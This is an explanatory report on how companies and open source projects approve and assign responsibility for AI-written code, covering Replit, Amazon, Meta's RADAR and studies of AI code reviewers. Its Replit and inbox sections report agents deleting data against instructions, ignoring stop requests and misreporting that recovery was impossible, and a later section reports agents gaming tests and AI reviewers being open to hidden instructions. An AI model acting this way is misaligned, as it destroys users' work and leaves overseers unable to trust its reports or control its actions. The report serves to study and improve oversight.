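Amazon could therefore have tightened review of its most important systems without adopting a rule specific to AI. It could also have proposed the sign-off rule and then dropped it, or the newspaper could have misread the note. The public record doesn't show which of these happened. Roytburg concludes that engineers would in any case understand that AI-assisted changes now get more scrutiny, but that is her interpretation, not something Amazon announced.

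The wiki incident is relevant to human approval even if no AI wrote any code. By Amazon's account, an engineer had the chance to reject the advice but followed it. A second approver who knew the wiki was out of date would have helped, but one who checked the advice against the same wiki would probably have approved it.

### The Replit database deletion

Jason Lemkin, a software investor, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the app's entire database of executive contacts during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", which it hadn't done.

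Lemkin shared screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a catastrophic failure of judgment. Those words are generated text and shouldn't count as evidence of why it ran the command. Its description of the damage was also unreliable. According to Lemkin's posts, reproduced by LatestLY, he was told that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, was impossible, but he later found that it worked. Fortune (2025) also reports that the data was recovered, but says Lemkin did it manually, while *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, which excerpts an interview with Replit's chief executive, credits the company with the recovery.

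Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database, which was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He promised to refund Lemkin and investigate. The company also began separating development databases from production ones automatically, improved its rollback system and worked on a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change live code.

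Lemkin had given a clear instruction, but the freeze existed only as text that the agent could read. The agent had the same access to the database during the freeze as before it. A system that enforced the freeze would have removed the agent's permission to change the production database, so the deletion would have failed whatever the agent tried.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. People who write such instructions keep the final decision only if something other than the agent checks for their approval, though they may believe the instruction is enough.

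### Whether extra sign-off prevents failures

After an outage, a company can easily require one more person to approve each change. The longest-running evidence on such approvals comes from DORA, a research programme on how organisations build and release software. Its 2019 report examined approval by people outside the team, such as a senior manager or a change advisory board (a committee that decides whether changes may go live). Organisations that relied on outside approval delivered software more slowly, and DORA found no evidence that those with a more formal external process had fewer failed changes.

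DORA's explanation is that heavier approval can slow releases and make each one larger and riskier. If a board meets every two weeks, 40 changes may wait for it and then go live together. If payments start failing that night, the engineers have 40 changes to investigate instead of one. DORA therefore warns against responding to failures with heavier approval.

Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the book *Accelerate* (2018), in which researchers found no correlation between external approval and the rate of failed changes, and concluded that such approval "simply doesn't work" to make systems more stable. The missing correlation doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it can't rule out some benefit. Organisations with fragile systems may add approvals because they have more failures, which would hide any improvement the approvals brought.

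Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, analysed more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made to live systems in 2019. Advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and in some firms the board rejected nothing all year. As with permission prompts, a high approval rate doesn't prove that nobody was checking, because teams may repair or withdraw weak changes before the meeting. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports the regulator's suggestion that the boards work more to prevent conflicts between changes than to test each one.

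The firms had good reason to want an effective check on changes, which caused 7.4% of all customer-facing incidents that year but 24% of the high-severity ones.

Forrester's *The New Change Management* describes survey research in which effective change management was strongly correlated with better availability, but sending every change to a board was not. This is only a correlation. DORA recommends that colleagues review work in progress, backed by automated tests and monitoring, with extra attention to risky changes.

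This evidence counts against distant committees more than against the rule the Financial Times attributed to Amazon. A senior engineer may work closely with whoever wrote the change and know the system well, which is close to the peer review DORA favours, but one who signs off forty unfamiliar changes a day is more like a distant committee. One company in Chen and Stratton's interviews made senior engineers approve all AI-generated code. Neither that company nor Amazon has published failure rates from before and after its rule took effect.

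The newer experiments concern people who approve an agent's actions one at a time. Yan had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. One group saw a prompt for every action, another relied on an automated check, and the third wrote rules in advance for which kinds of action to allow, forbid or ask about.

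People with standing rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions. The group that saw every prompt blocked about 60%, and the automated check blocked about 54%. The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 they wrote, and often said yes when asked. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group.

Yan's participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. The tasks were very different, and an unrequested purchase in a simulation isn't the same as a destructive command. But Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, more than a third of which should have been refused, while many of the testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones. This suggests that human approval catches more when prompts are few and a large share of them should be refused, though no experiment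 has varied these conditions directly.

Better approval prompts might help too. Salerno and colleagues recommend that a prompt show whether and how the user can undo an action, and ask for extra confirmation when recovery would be difficult. In the payment example, the program could show "deletes 412 charges from the live database, last backup nine days ago" instead of `python prepare_tests.py`. A developer could then refuse to run the script within a few seconds, without opening it.

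## Who answers for an accepted change

A clearer prompt would help a developer refuse a harmful script, but some harmful changes will still get through. Someone then has to explain the change, repair it and answer for the damage. When a person wrote the code, colleagues could start with the author. That person had produced the change and vouched for it by submitting it, usually understood it, and often maintained it afterwards. When an agent writes the code, different parties can hold those roles.

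Suppose an agent writes the retry rule, and the developer who asked for it reads only the agent's summary. A reviewer who joined last week approves the change. The only engineer who understands how the bank treats duplicate charges never sees the pull request. Three weeks later, an engineer on night duty gets the complaints and has to maintain code that nobody can explain to her. The platform lists the developer as co-author, although he did none of the four things an author used to do.

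The night engineer could ask the agent why it wrote the rule that way, but she couldn't rely on the answer. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) points out that reviewers can't question a language model about its intent as they would a colleague. At best they get a transcript of its reasoning, which may be made up.

### Changes that nobody can explain

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 24% of respondents said that at least half the time they met authors who couldn't explain or justify a change. Of those who could compare this with the time before AI-assisted coding, 49% said it happened more often now and 26% said less often. One interviewee recalled asking an author about a choice in the code and being told, "AI just did this and I left it like that".

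Authors may still be checking their work. Of the respondents, 31% said pull requests now lacked the reasoning needed for an effective review more often, and 33% said less often. Respondents also reported no clear change in how often they found problems the author should have caught. An author may have tested the retry rule properly and still be unable to explain why it waits two seconds between attempts.

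A reviewer who uses AI can also take on extra responsibility. One interviewee avoided running an AI review on a colleague's pull request because whoever ran it would have to verify everything it produced.

The remedy respondents most often ranked among their two most helpful was expecting authors to review their own changes before submitting them. About 41% had used this or seen it used, and 27% put it in their top two. It makes sense as a first step because an author who has read the code is more likely to be able to answer questions about it.

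Rahman and colleagues asked respondents what would most often make them stop reviewing a change and ask for more information. For human-written changes, 14.6% of respondents cited unclear ownership, compared with 29.3% for AI-authored changes. Ownership here means a named person's duty to understand, explain and maintain the change after the team accepts it. Technical reasons hardly differed; for example, 47.7% cited missing or weak tests for human-written changes and 46.9% for AI-authored ones.

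Rahman and colleagues report in the companion paper that 41.8% of respondents want evidence that a known person will maintain AI-authored code before they review it. One respondent doesn't treat a mostly AI-generated pull request as ready for review if no human can explain or maintain it.

Respondents chose the information that would most help them review a change efficiently. The share who chose a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change" was 16.3% for human-written changes and 33.9% for AI-authored ones, while the share who chose a named maintenance owner was about the same for both (13.8% and 12.6%). Rahman and colleagues infer that reviewers want someone to accept responsibility, and that a name alone isn't enough. But the options overlap, so a respondent who had already picked a promise to maintain the code had less reason to pick a named maintainer too.

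Reviewers treat the person who prompted the agent as only a partial substitute for an author. When difficult logic is unclear, 70.9% ask the author of a human-written change to clarify it, but only 50.0% ask the prompter of an AI-written one.

Rahman and colleagues use the term "understanding and ownership debt" for what builds up when a team merges code that no person can explain or has agreed to look after. The code may be short, tidy and correct, but problems arise when the bank changes its rules and someone has to work out which old rules the code relied on. Rahman and colleagues did not follow any changes after merging, so this is a plausible risk that nobody has yet measured. A written promise is weak protection against it, because a submitter can paste one into every pull request. Asking the submitter what happens if the bank takes six seconds to respond tests whether they understand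 the code.

### How review spreads responsibility

Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025), in *Accountability in Code Review*, interviewed 16 engineers to study why engineers feel answerable for their code. The interviewees mentioned personal standards, professional integrity, pride and reputation, and one said, "If anything goes wrong, it falls on me."

They then ran four focus groups with 23 freelance developers in February 2024. In the first hour, participants played roles such as junior developer or team lead and reviewed prepared Python code together. As they did, they began to talk about responsibility as shared. One said that after approving a change, "I'm also on the line at that point, not just the author".

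In the second hour, participants discussed ChatGPT 4's reviews of code that 18 of them had written. Many thought the reviews were good, and one was impressed by how well ChatGPT had understood the code. But participants no longer felt that anyone shared the responsibility, and one said that with a language model as reviewer, "I'll be the only person responsible". Alami and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of reciprocity. Unlike a colleague, a language model can't lose standing along with the author when it approves bad code. Participants also missed the recognition they get from peers, and doubted that the model knew enough about the rest of their code.

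That last doubt may have faded, since current agents can read a whole repository, but the lack of reciprocity doesn't depend on how capable the model is. *Engagement in Code Review* (Alami et al., 2025), a later study, found that engineers whose code a language model reviewed still felt accountable, but to their own professional standards rather than to their peers. That may be enough for a conscientious engineer on a quiet day, but it is less reassuring before a deadline, when the thought of letting a colleague down might have made her run one more test.

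Both studies concern how responsible people feel, and neither shows that shared responsibility produces better code. Sharing responsibility can also mean that nobody tests a change, if the author leaves the testing to the reviewer and the reviewer assumes the author has done it.

The same problem arises when an AI writes the change. A reviewer who approves an agent's overnight fix has no human author to share the responsibility with, unless the person who set up the agent accepts some of it. If the reviewer is also automated, the first person to feel responsible may be the engineer on night duty.

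### What an approval proves

After a failure, a company can look up who approved the change. Farrag and Saber (2026) argue in *Where Accountability Lives* that this shows less than people assume. An approval records that someone with the authority to approve the change did so, but not what that person understood. This was true before agents existed.

Farrag and Saber compared the documentation of four coding agents with 18 contracts and policies from seven companies. They found that the terms make the customer responsible for what the agent produces, but they found no record in the documentation that would show whether the customer had checked it.

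The mismatch is clearest for the coding tool Cursor. Its terms make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion, but its documentation describes a product that evaluates suggestions itself and records the result as an approval. Suppose a product like this approved the retry rule because its risk fell below a threshold a manager had set months earlier. Under terms like Cursor's, the customer would answer for the double charges even though no person had judged the change.

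These terms divide responsibility only between the vendor and the customer, so when the customer is a company, they don't settle which of its employees should answer for an accepted change. The study covers what vendors publish, not what their customers do. Its claims about missing documentation call for some caution, because Farrag and Saber tested eight of them and readers refuted five.

A team can make its approvals more informative by asking the reviewer to add a sentence about what she checked, such as "Confirmed that both attempts carry the same key; did not test a late answer from the bank." This takes less than a minute to write. With that note, the night engineer would know where to look, and there would be evidence that the reviewer had examined something.

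### Rules that open source projects have adopted

Open source projects have begun to write down what they expect from people who submit AI-authored changes. Most of the 118 policies that Hora and Robbes (2026) examined in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* allow AI assistance.

A larger study followed in September. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 policies, 245 of them from the 2,000 most popular repositories and 36 from other well-known projects and organisations.

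| What the policy does | Share of 281 policies |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code contributions | 83.3% |
| Forbids it | 14.9% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing or testing the code | 67.3% |
| Requires disclosure | 48.8% |
| Makes the human contributor accountable | 43.4% |

The later study found a higher share of permissive policies than the 78% in the earlier study, but this doesn't prove that projects have become more welcoming. The later study covered more projects and also searched instruction files for coding agents, which are more likely to exist where maintainers already accept AI. The researchers detected no policy in about seven in eight of the 2,000 repositories. The rules are also still changing, and maintainers had already revised about half of the 92 dedicated policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked.

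Two of the policies that Hora and Robbes quote show how much projects differ on AI contributions. The maintainers of uv, a Python package manager, support the use of AI for coding but reject autonomous agents and require a person who understands the work. Contributors answer for the code they publish, and the maintainers add that "we are responsible for any code we merge and release". PostgREST, which gives programs access to a database over the web, has one of the strictest policies. It forbids contributions of any content created with the help of AI tools.

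A developer could submit the agent's retry rule under rules like uv's if he understood what happens when the bank responds late. PostgREST's ban would stop him from submitting it even if he had found and fixed the double charge. The ban makes it more likely that whoever produces a change understands it, because it is hard to write a retry rule by hand without thinking about when it will run. But maintainers can't reliably tell whether a contributor used AI, so the ban relies heavily on honesty. Maintainers with a policy like uv's can at least ask the contributor to explain the code. Ghostty, a terminal program, goes further and expects contributors to be able to explain their changes without AI, though its maintainers can't easily check that in a written discussion.

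Neither approach guarantees that the contributor will still be around when the code breaks. The machine-learning library Keras has a policy that places ultimate responsibility "entirely with the human author". But a volunteer project can't make that author return a year later to fix a fault, so the maintainers will probably have to. The uv policy is more realistic about this.

Disclosure rules can help reviewers learn which tool wrote the code, but they don't identify who will maintain it. Projects disagree about the form of disclosure. Some want a line in the commit message that begins "Assisted-by", while others forbid the "Co-authored-by" line that some agents add by default.

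Developers often mention AI in commit messages without crediting it for the code. Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, analysed 14,300 commits and found explicit disclosure in only 29.5%. The rate was 80.5% for commits involving Claude and 9.0% for those involving Copilot, a gap so large that the tools' default settings may explain much of it. The true disclosure rate is probably lower than 29.5%, because Kraishan found the commits by searching their messages for the names of AI tools and related terms, which misses developers who used AI without mentioning it. Commits with explicit disclosure drew 23% more questions, so a developer who wants quick approval has some reason not to disclose AI use.

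### Blame without control

Naming a responsible person can also be unfair to that person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human operator for a failure the operator had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) explains that the nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame when a wider system fails, often because that person's failure to step in is the easiest part to see.

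Its example is the safety driver of an Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver had been negligent, but engineering failures were also well documented. Prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit, and only the driver, who pleaded guilty, was held criminally liable.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes Elish on a similar pattern in aviation. An autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification process recognised, so the only possible malfunction was the pilot's. Likewise, in code review, if the tests passed, the automated reviewer found no problems and the agent did what the prompt asked, the approval is the only step left to blame. Amazon also placed the fault with people when it attributed the Cost Explorer disruption to "user error", though it did not publicly blame an individual approver.

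*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) describes some operators in military teams who know what is happening but feel like a cog in the machine, and others who don't know what is happening. A reviewer with 40 pull requests to approve in a morning could be in either position.

A good reply to this criticism is that people have little reason to examine a change when nobody in particular answers for it, but a named approver knows she will be held responsible for any fault. The participant who felt "on the line" after approving a change described this effect.

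The earlier formula for a reviewer under pressure, p × b < d, shows when the reply works, because naming an approver raises b, the trouble a fault would cause her personally. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the retry rule is faulty, and holding it up would cause her five hours of trouble. If the whole team shares the blame, a fault would cause her 20 hours of trouble. The expected trouble from approving is two hours, less than the five from delay, so she approves. If the company names her as the responsible approver, a fault might cause her 80 hours of trouble. The expected trouble from approving is then eight hours, so she holds the change until someone has checked it.

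This works only if she has effective control. Each of the four conditions can fail in a way that leaves her with the blame and customers with the double charge:

- She can't judge the change. If she doesn't know how the bank treats duplicates, she may put the risk at 1%. The expected cost is then 0.8 hours, and she approves despite the threat of blame.
- She has no time. She may know enough to spot the double charge, but in three minutes she never gets as far as the question.
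- She can't afford to refuse. If holding up the change would cost her 20 hours of trouble, or a good performance review, she approves a change she doubts.
- Her refusal doesn't stop the change. If a colleague can dismiss her objection and merge anyway, looking harder achieves nothing.

When all four conditions hold, the approver can fairly be expected to answer for her decision, and naming her probably improves the review. When one fails, more of the responsibility belongs to whoever could have fixed it, such as the manager who set the quota or the administrator who let anyone dismiss an objection. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, similarly advises assigning responsibility only where control exists. The European Union's AI Act also links responsibility to control for high-risk AI systems. According to Farrag and Saber, organisations that use such systems must assign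 oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to exercise it, though nothing in the Act's classification makes coding agents high-risk.

Responsibility can also be divided, as in the Uber case, where the driver was negligent and the engineering was poor. A reviewer who had an hour and the right knowledge but approved the retry rule without reading it should answer for that approval. If the agent later raised the number of attempts from three to ten, the team that let her approval stand should answer for the extra charges.

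### Approval of code that affects the accounts

Some companies keep human approval for certain code because they have to satisfy an auditor. Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers of listed companies must assess each year whether their controls over financial reporting work, and at larger companies an outside auditor must examine those controls too. The auditor usually wants to know whether someone authorised and tested the changes to systems that feed the accounts, and whether one person could write and release such a change alone.

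These controls could cover the sales-tax refactor, because it changes what the company charges and what it owes the tax authorities. The Act doesn't require a person to read every pull request, and a company could try to show its auditor that automated checks are enough. But auditors already know how to test a recorded approval by a second employee, while a new automated control would need its own proof that it works. A company may therefore find it simpler to keep a human approver for billing, tax and accounting code, even if it lets software approve changes elsewhere. The auditor would still see only that the approver had accepted the refactor, not whether she had tried it on three items at 99 cents.

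## Which changes still need a human reviewer

A company that keeps a human approver for its accounting code still has to decide which other code changes need human review. Some organisations want a person to review every change an AI writes. Others let software approve the changes that look safest, and a few have no human code review.

### The case for each position

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice, has some of the strictest guidance. Its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* tells developers to give every AI-generated change a human owner and to merge it only after a developer has reviewed and understood it. Approval by an AI reviewer doesn't count. Defra, Britain's environment department, also wants a human to approve code before it is merged, and a second reviewer to check security-critical code.

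OWASP's best argument for human review is that the evidence for a generated change often comes from the agent that wrote it, which may have deleted or weakened a failing test. Adding an AI reviewer doesn't fully solve this, because it can follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in the pull request. But OWASP also warns that human reviewers concentrate on the change they expected and miss edits to other files. It therefore recommends automated checks that flag unexpected edits, so even human review relies on software to direct people's attention.

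Newman and colleagues group OWASP with Debian, a volunteer project that maintains a free operating system, but Debian asks for less than OWASP does. In August 2026, Debian's developers voted on eight policies. The project's *General Resolution* (2026) records that a ban on AI-assisted contributions failed, with 144 voters ranking it above "none of the above" and 257 ranking it below. Debian "added no new gate", according to Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*. Under the winning policy, contributors should understand, review and test AI output before they submit it, but a second person doesn't have to review it.

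Debian argues that a change should meet the same standard whatever tool produced it, and that whoever submits it should be responsible for it. This avoids arguments about how much of a change an AI wrote. But the only person who checks the change may be the one who most wants it accepted.

StrongDM, a security software company, has gone furthest in removing human review. Its AI team's rules forbid people to write code or review it, according to *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026). Willison (2026), who saw a demonstration, calls this approach the "Dark Factory", Dan Shapiro's term, after factories that need no lights because only robots work in them.

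McCarthy, StrongDM's chief technology officer, doesn't argue that ordinary tests are enough. The team's agents cheated on them, for example by making a function always return "true". So the team wrote "scenarios", which describe what a user is trying to do from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase so agents couldn't rewrite them to suit the code. An AI model estimates what fraction of the test runs would satisfy the user. The team also built working copies of outside services such as Slack and Jira so it could run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures too dangerous to try on the real services.

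The retry rule from the earlier example shows why this might work better than reading code. A reviewer has to think of the case in which the bank takes the money but answers too late. A copy of the bank that sometimes does this would produce the double charge repeatedly, but only if whoever built the copy knew that the bank behaved this way. The satisfaction score could also hide the fault. If 990 of 1,000 runs satisfy the user, the score is 99%, even if the other ten all charge the customer twice. McCarthy's post gives no figures for faults that reached customers, so it doesn't show whether the method is as safe as human review.

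### How Meta's RADAR sorts changes

Meta's engineers now produce more changes than reviewers can keep up with, so its RADAR system approves some low-risk changes and sends the rest to people. The argument for this is that a reviewer could use the twenty minutes spent on a harmless cleanup to review a change to the payment code instead.

According to Adams and colleagues, RADAR first sorts changes by source. Some come from a fixed program that makes the same kind of edit in many places. Engineers can approve such a program once, and its changes then skip the risk score and the AI review. When a language model generates the edits, the result can vary, so each change goes through the full process. Many of these changes come from RACER, Meta's coding agent, which follows prepared prompts called "runbooks", each written for one kind of job, such as removing unused code.

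RADAR then applies eligibility rules. It sends a change to a person if the change touches open source code, needs additional reviews, or affects code under Sarbanes-Oxley controls. Over the previous 60 days, a runbook must have had no production incidents, few reverts, few rejections by people, and enough merged changes to judge it by. Each runbook also has a daily limit, from 10 to 2,000 changes. Human authors need a suitable role and a place in an on-call rotation, and engineering interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days.

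Next, a machine-learning model ranks the change by how likely it is to cause a production incident. The default limits depend on the source:

| Source of the change | Changes that can pass the risk check |
|---|---|
| Trusted runbooks | The safest 50% |
| Other agents | The safest 20% |
| Human authors | The safest 5% |

People face the strictest limit, even though reviewers usually say they trust human work more. Adams and colleagues say only that human and automated changes differ in risk and volume. A likely reason is that a trusted runbook does one narrow job, so its past changes closely resemble the next one, whereas an engineer with an excellent record may be changing something she has never touched before. Parts of Meta can set their own limits, and one has relaxed its limit for automated changes so far that the score effectively no longer filters them.

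An AI reviewer then reads the code. It approves a change only if every part belongs to a category Meta considers safe, such as reformatting or removing unused code, and if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. If there is any sign of a logic error, a security hole or a large structural change, the whole change goes to a person. The automated builds and tests must also be in an acceptable state.

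An automated change that passes everything still waits for a set time before it merges, and a person can reject it during that delay. A human author whose change passes can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to review it. The author can still choose to wait for a reviewer.

The earlier sales-tax refactor could qualify as safe under this system, because refactoring that doesn't change behaviour is an approved category. It would probably go to a person anyway, since tax code is likely to fall under Sarbanes-Oxley controls. The retry rule is a harder case, because the safe categories include defensive additions and better error handling, and retrying a failed payment looks like both. Unless the risk score stopped the change, RADAR would depend on the AI reviewer to catch the double charge.

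### Ten harmful changes in a thousand

In an illustrative example from Adams and colleagues, the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose engineers and agents submit 1,000 changes, of which 10 would cause an incident.

| | Changes | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| Not flagged | 900 | 4 | 0.44% |
| All | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

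A change flagged by the score is 13.5 times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one. But 94 of the 100 flagged changes are harmless, so a reviewer who reads only flagged changes will still approve most of them.

Four harmful changes remain among the other 900, but with a limit of 50%, RADAR could release only the 500 rated safest. If the score couldn't distinguish between the 900, those 500 would include about 2.2 of the four harmful changes on average (4 × 500/900). The average would be 0.9 with a limit of 20% and 0.2 with a limit of 5%. A useful score should do better, and the AI review and tests may stop some of the harmful changes that remain.

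Whether people should read all 1,000 changes or only the flagged ones depends on how much time they have. Let c be the share of harmful changes they catch when they read everything, and s the share they catch when they read only the flagged changes. Reading only the flagged ones catches more if

6 × s > 10 × c

Suppose the reviewers have 50 hours, enough to spend 3 minutes on each of the 1,000 changes or 30 minutes on each of the 100 flagged ones. If they catch 30% of harmful changes in 3 minutes and 70% in 30 minutes, reading everything catches 3 of the 10 harmful changes, while reading only the flagged changes catches 4.2 of the 6 in that group. But if they had time to catch 65% while reading everything, they would catch 6.5, more than the flagged group contains. Selective review makes most sense when reviewers are already too busy to read everything properly.

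### What Meta's results can show

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, or 62%. Changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes.

RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, so these figures don't show that it reviews code better than people do. In the example above, the changes the score doesn't flag have less than a thirteenth of the incident rate of the flagged ones, even before any review. RADAR also uses several other filters, and people review the changes it rates as too risky.

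Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes at random. Their statistical tests show that the differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the tests can't separate RADAR's effect from the effect of choosing easier changes. Meta could separate the two by sending a random share of eligible changes to human reviewers and comparing the outcomes. In a footnote, they add that experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. That would be encouraging, but they don't report how many incidents there were or how the experts decided.

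Meta also relaxed one risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues say this didn't make production less safe. But they report only combined revert and incident rates for all the reviewed changes, not separate rates from before and after the switch. A small group of worse changes that entered after the switch could therefore fail to show up in the average.

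The RADAR paper also reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. The figure may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer than RADAR's (4.3 times as long), a reduction of about 77%, or that they took 3.3 times as long, a reduction of about 70%. Either would be a large reduction, but the paper doesn't show which calculation produced the figure.

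### Whether AI reviewers solve the problem

A team that can't build something like RADAR can still buy an AI reviewer. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 82% of respondents had themselves used AI to review code. Most users thought it improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it made them faster, while 11% said slower.

Reviewers who used the AI tool had slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. The interviews suggest that overloaded reviewers turn to AI for help, so the tool probably didn't cause the overload. Some might have fallen even further behind without it.

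AI may not speed up reviews enough. The invented team from earlier had 540 minutes a day for 30 changes. If AI cut a proper review from 30 minutes to 24, the team would still need 720 minutes. Reviewers also spend some of the time saved checking the AI's comments, which 28% of respondents found difficult or slow at least half the time, and 54% said the comments missed important issues at least half the time.

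In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured such misses in November 2026, using 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 passed a benchmark's tests, but the researchers classified 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. Three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. The models could read the whole codebase and run their own tests.

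| Model | Wrong patches accepted: low effort | Medium | High | Correct patches rejected at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 2 of 35 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 3 of 35 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 4 of 35 |

Shen and colleagues calculate that 167 of every 1,000 Django patches that pass the ordinary tests are wrong. Given 1,000 patches with that share of errors, Opus at high effort would accept about 76 of the wrong ones and reject about 48 correct ones. About 91% of the patches it accepted would be correct, up from 83% without a reviewer. That is a useful improvement for about 12 cents a review, but a team that merged everything Opus accepted would still merge many faults.

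The researchers may have been too strict about what counts as wrong. An AI check of the labels flagged 32 of the 55 patches labeled wrong, because the original bug report may not require what the failing test checks. Approving some of these patches may have been reasonable, and without the 32, the advantage of high effort is no longer statistically supported. Shen's group, Trust My Bot, makes a tool that uses an AI reviewer as a gate, so it has a reason to make AI review look good. That makes the unflattering result more believable.

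Repeating the same AI review may add little, even though Newman and colleagues' respondents rated running several passes or several agents on the same pull request among the highest of the AI strategies. When Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 patches a second time at high effort, it changed none of its verdicts. A different model, or one with different instructions, might still notice something new.

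Shen and colleagues' reviewers had to decide whether a real bug fix was correct. RADAR's AI reviewer has an easier job, because it has to recognise changes that belong to a few safe categories and can pass anything doubtful to a person.

Companies mostly seem to add AI review to human review instead of replacing it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. CodeRabbit sponsored the survey. It sells AI code review, so it benefits if companies see review as a bottleneck. 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those agents wrote, but 82% said developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand before it merges.

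People who review code don't always fully understand it. Of the respondents, 58% said they understand the intent of the AI-generated code but not every detail. At 74% of respondents' organisations, a person always or usually checks what the AI reviewer flags. Those checks catch false alarms, but in Shen and colleagues' study the reviewers' main mistake was flagging nothing when the patch was wrong.

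### Protecting reviewers' attention

Newman and colleagues' respondents also rated several ways other than AI review to reduce reviewers' workload. The last column of this table divides the second figure by the first, which shows roughly what share of the people who knew a strategy put it among their two most helpful.

| Strategy | Used or seen | In top two | Rough share of those who knew it |
|---|---|---|---|
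| Authors review their own changes first | 41% | 27% | 66% |
| Reviewers get more context on the author's intent | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% | 48% |
| Authors ask for review only when a change is ready | 41% | 15% | 37% |
| The team blocks changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% | 61% |
| The team assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% | 35% |
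| Training, or sessions for sharing knowledge and tools | 12% | 10% | 83% |

Self-review and context on intent do well on both measures. Training has the highest figure in the last column, but few people had experienced it, and someone who had experienced only two strategies could easily have chosen both. The researchers also didn't measure whether any strategy caught more faults.

The favourites move work from the reviewer to the author, who already knows what the change is for. If the retry rule's author writes "retry when the bank doesn't answer, but never charge twice", the reviewer knows what to check, and the author may notice that the code doesn't do what the description says. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors go through rounds of AI review before they ask a person. The author would then deal with the AI's mistaken comments, and the reviewer would see a cleaner change.

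Reviewers also choose where to focus. More than half (57%) concentrate on particular things within a pull request, 36% adjust their attention to the risk, and 30% have narrowed the part of the codebase they review. Respondents rated these about equally helpful. Reviewing less of the codebase has an extra advantage, because someone who reviews mostly payment changes learns how the bank behaves, but it works only if somebody else covers the code they no longer review.

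Most respondents (71%) said their reviewing had shifted towards broader concerns such as design and intent. This makes sense if software reliably catches the smaller faults. But a fault like the double charge can come from a single line of code, and a reviewer who approves the idea of retrying failed payments may never read that line.

### Setting the rules instead of judging each change

Companies no longer have to build their own systems for rule-based approval. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, reports that Anthropic launched a product in beta whose agents review pull requests, fix them and handle approvals. According to Anthropic's *Claude Ship*, the agents apply the approval policy a team has chosen. People at StrongDM don't approve code at all, and instead specify what the software should do and correct the system as a whole.

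People in these arrangements still have authority, but they use it before anyone has written the change. A manager who bars agents from merging payment code blocks every such change in advance, as long as the software enforces the rule. She can also spend a whole day on the decision, which no reviewer could do for a ten-line change. But the decision is harder to judge because she has to foresee what could go wrong without seeing the code. If she allows "better error handling", she may not realise that she has allowed the retry rule.

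She can also come under pressure to loosen the rules. Raising a limit from 25% to 50% speeds up many people's work at once, and lowering it again puts their changes back in the queue. Incidents caused by the higher limit may come months later, and few people will connect them with it.

Few people could use RADAR's delay before merging to judge individual changes at scale, though it seems to preserve their right to do so. RADAR has reviewed up to 25,000 changes a day. If 60% of them were automated changes waiting to merge, looking at each for one minute would take 250 hours a day. The delay gives someone effective control only if she gets a short list of the changes that affect her own code and has time to read them.

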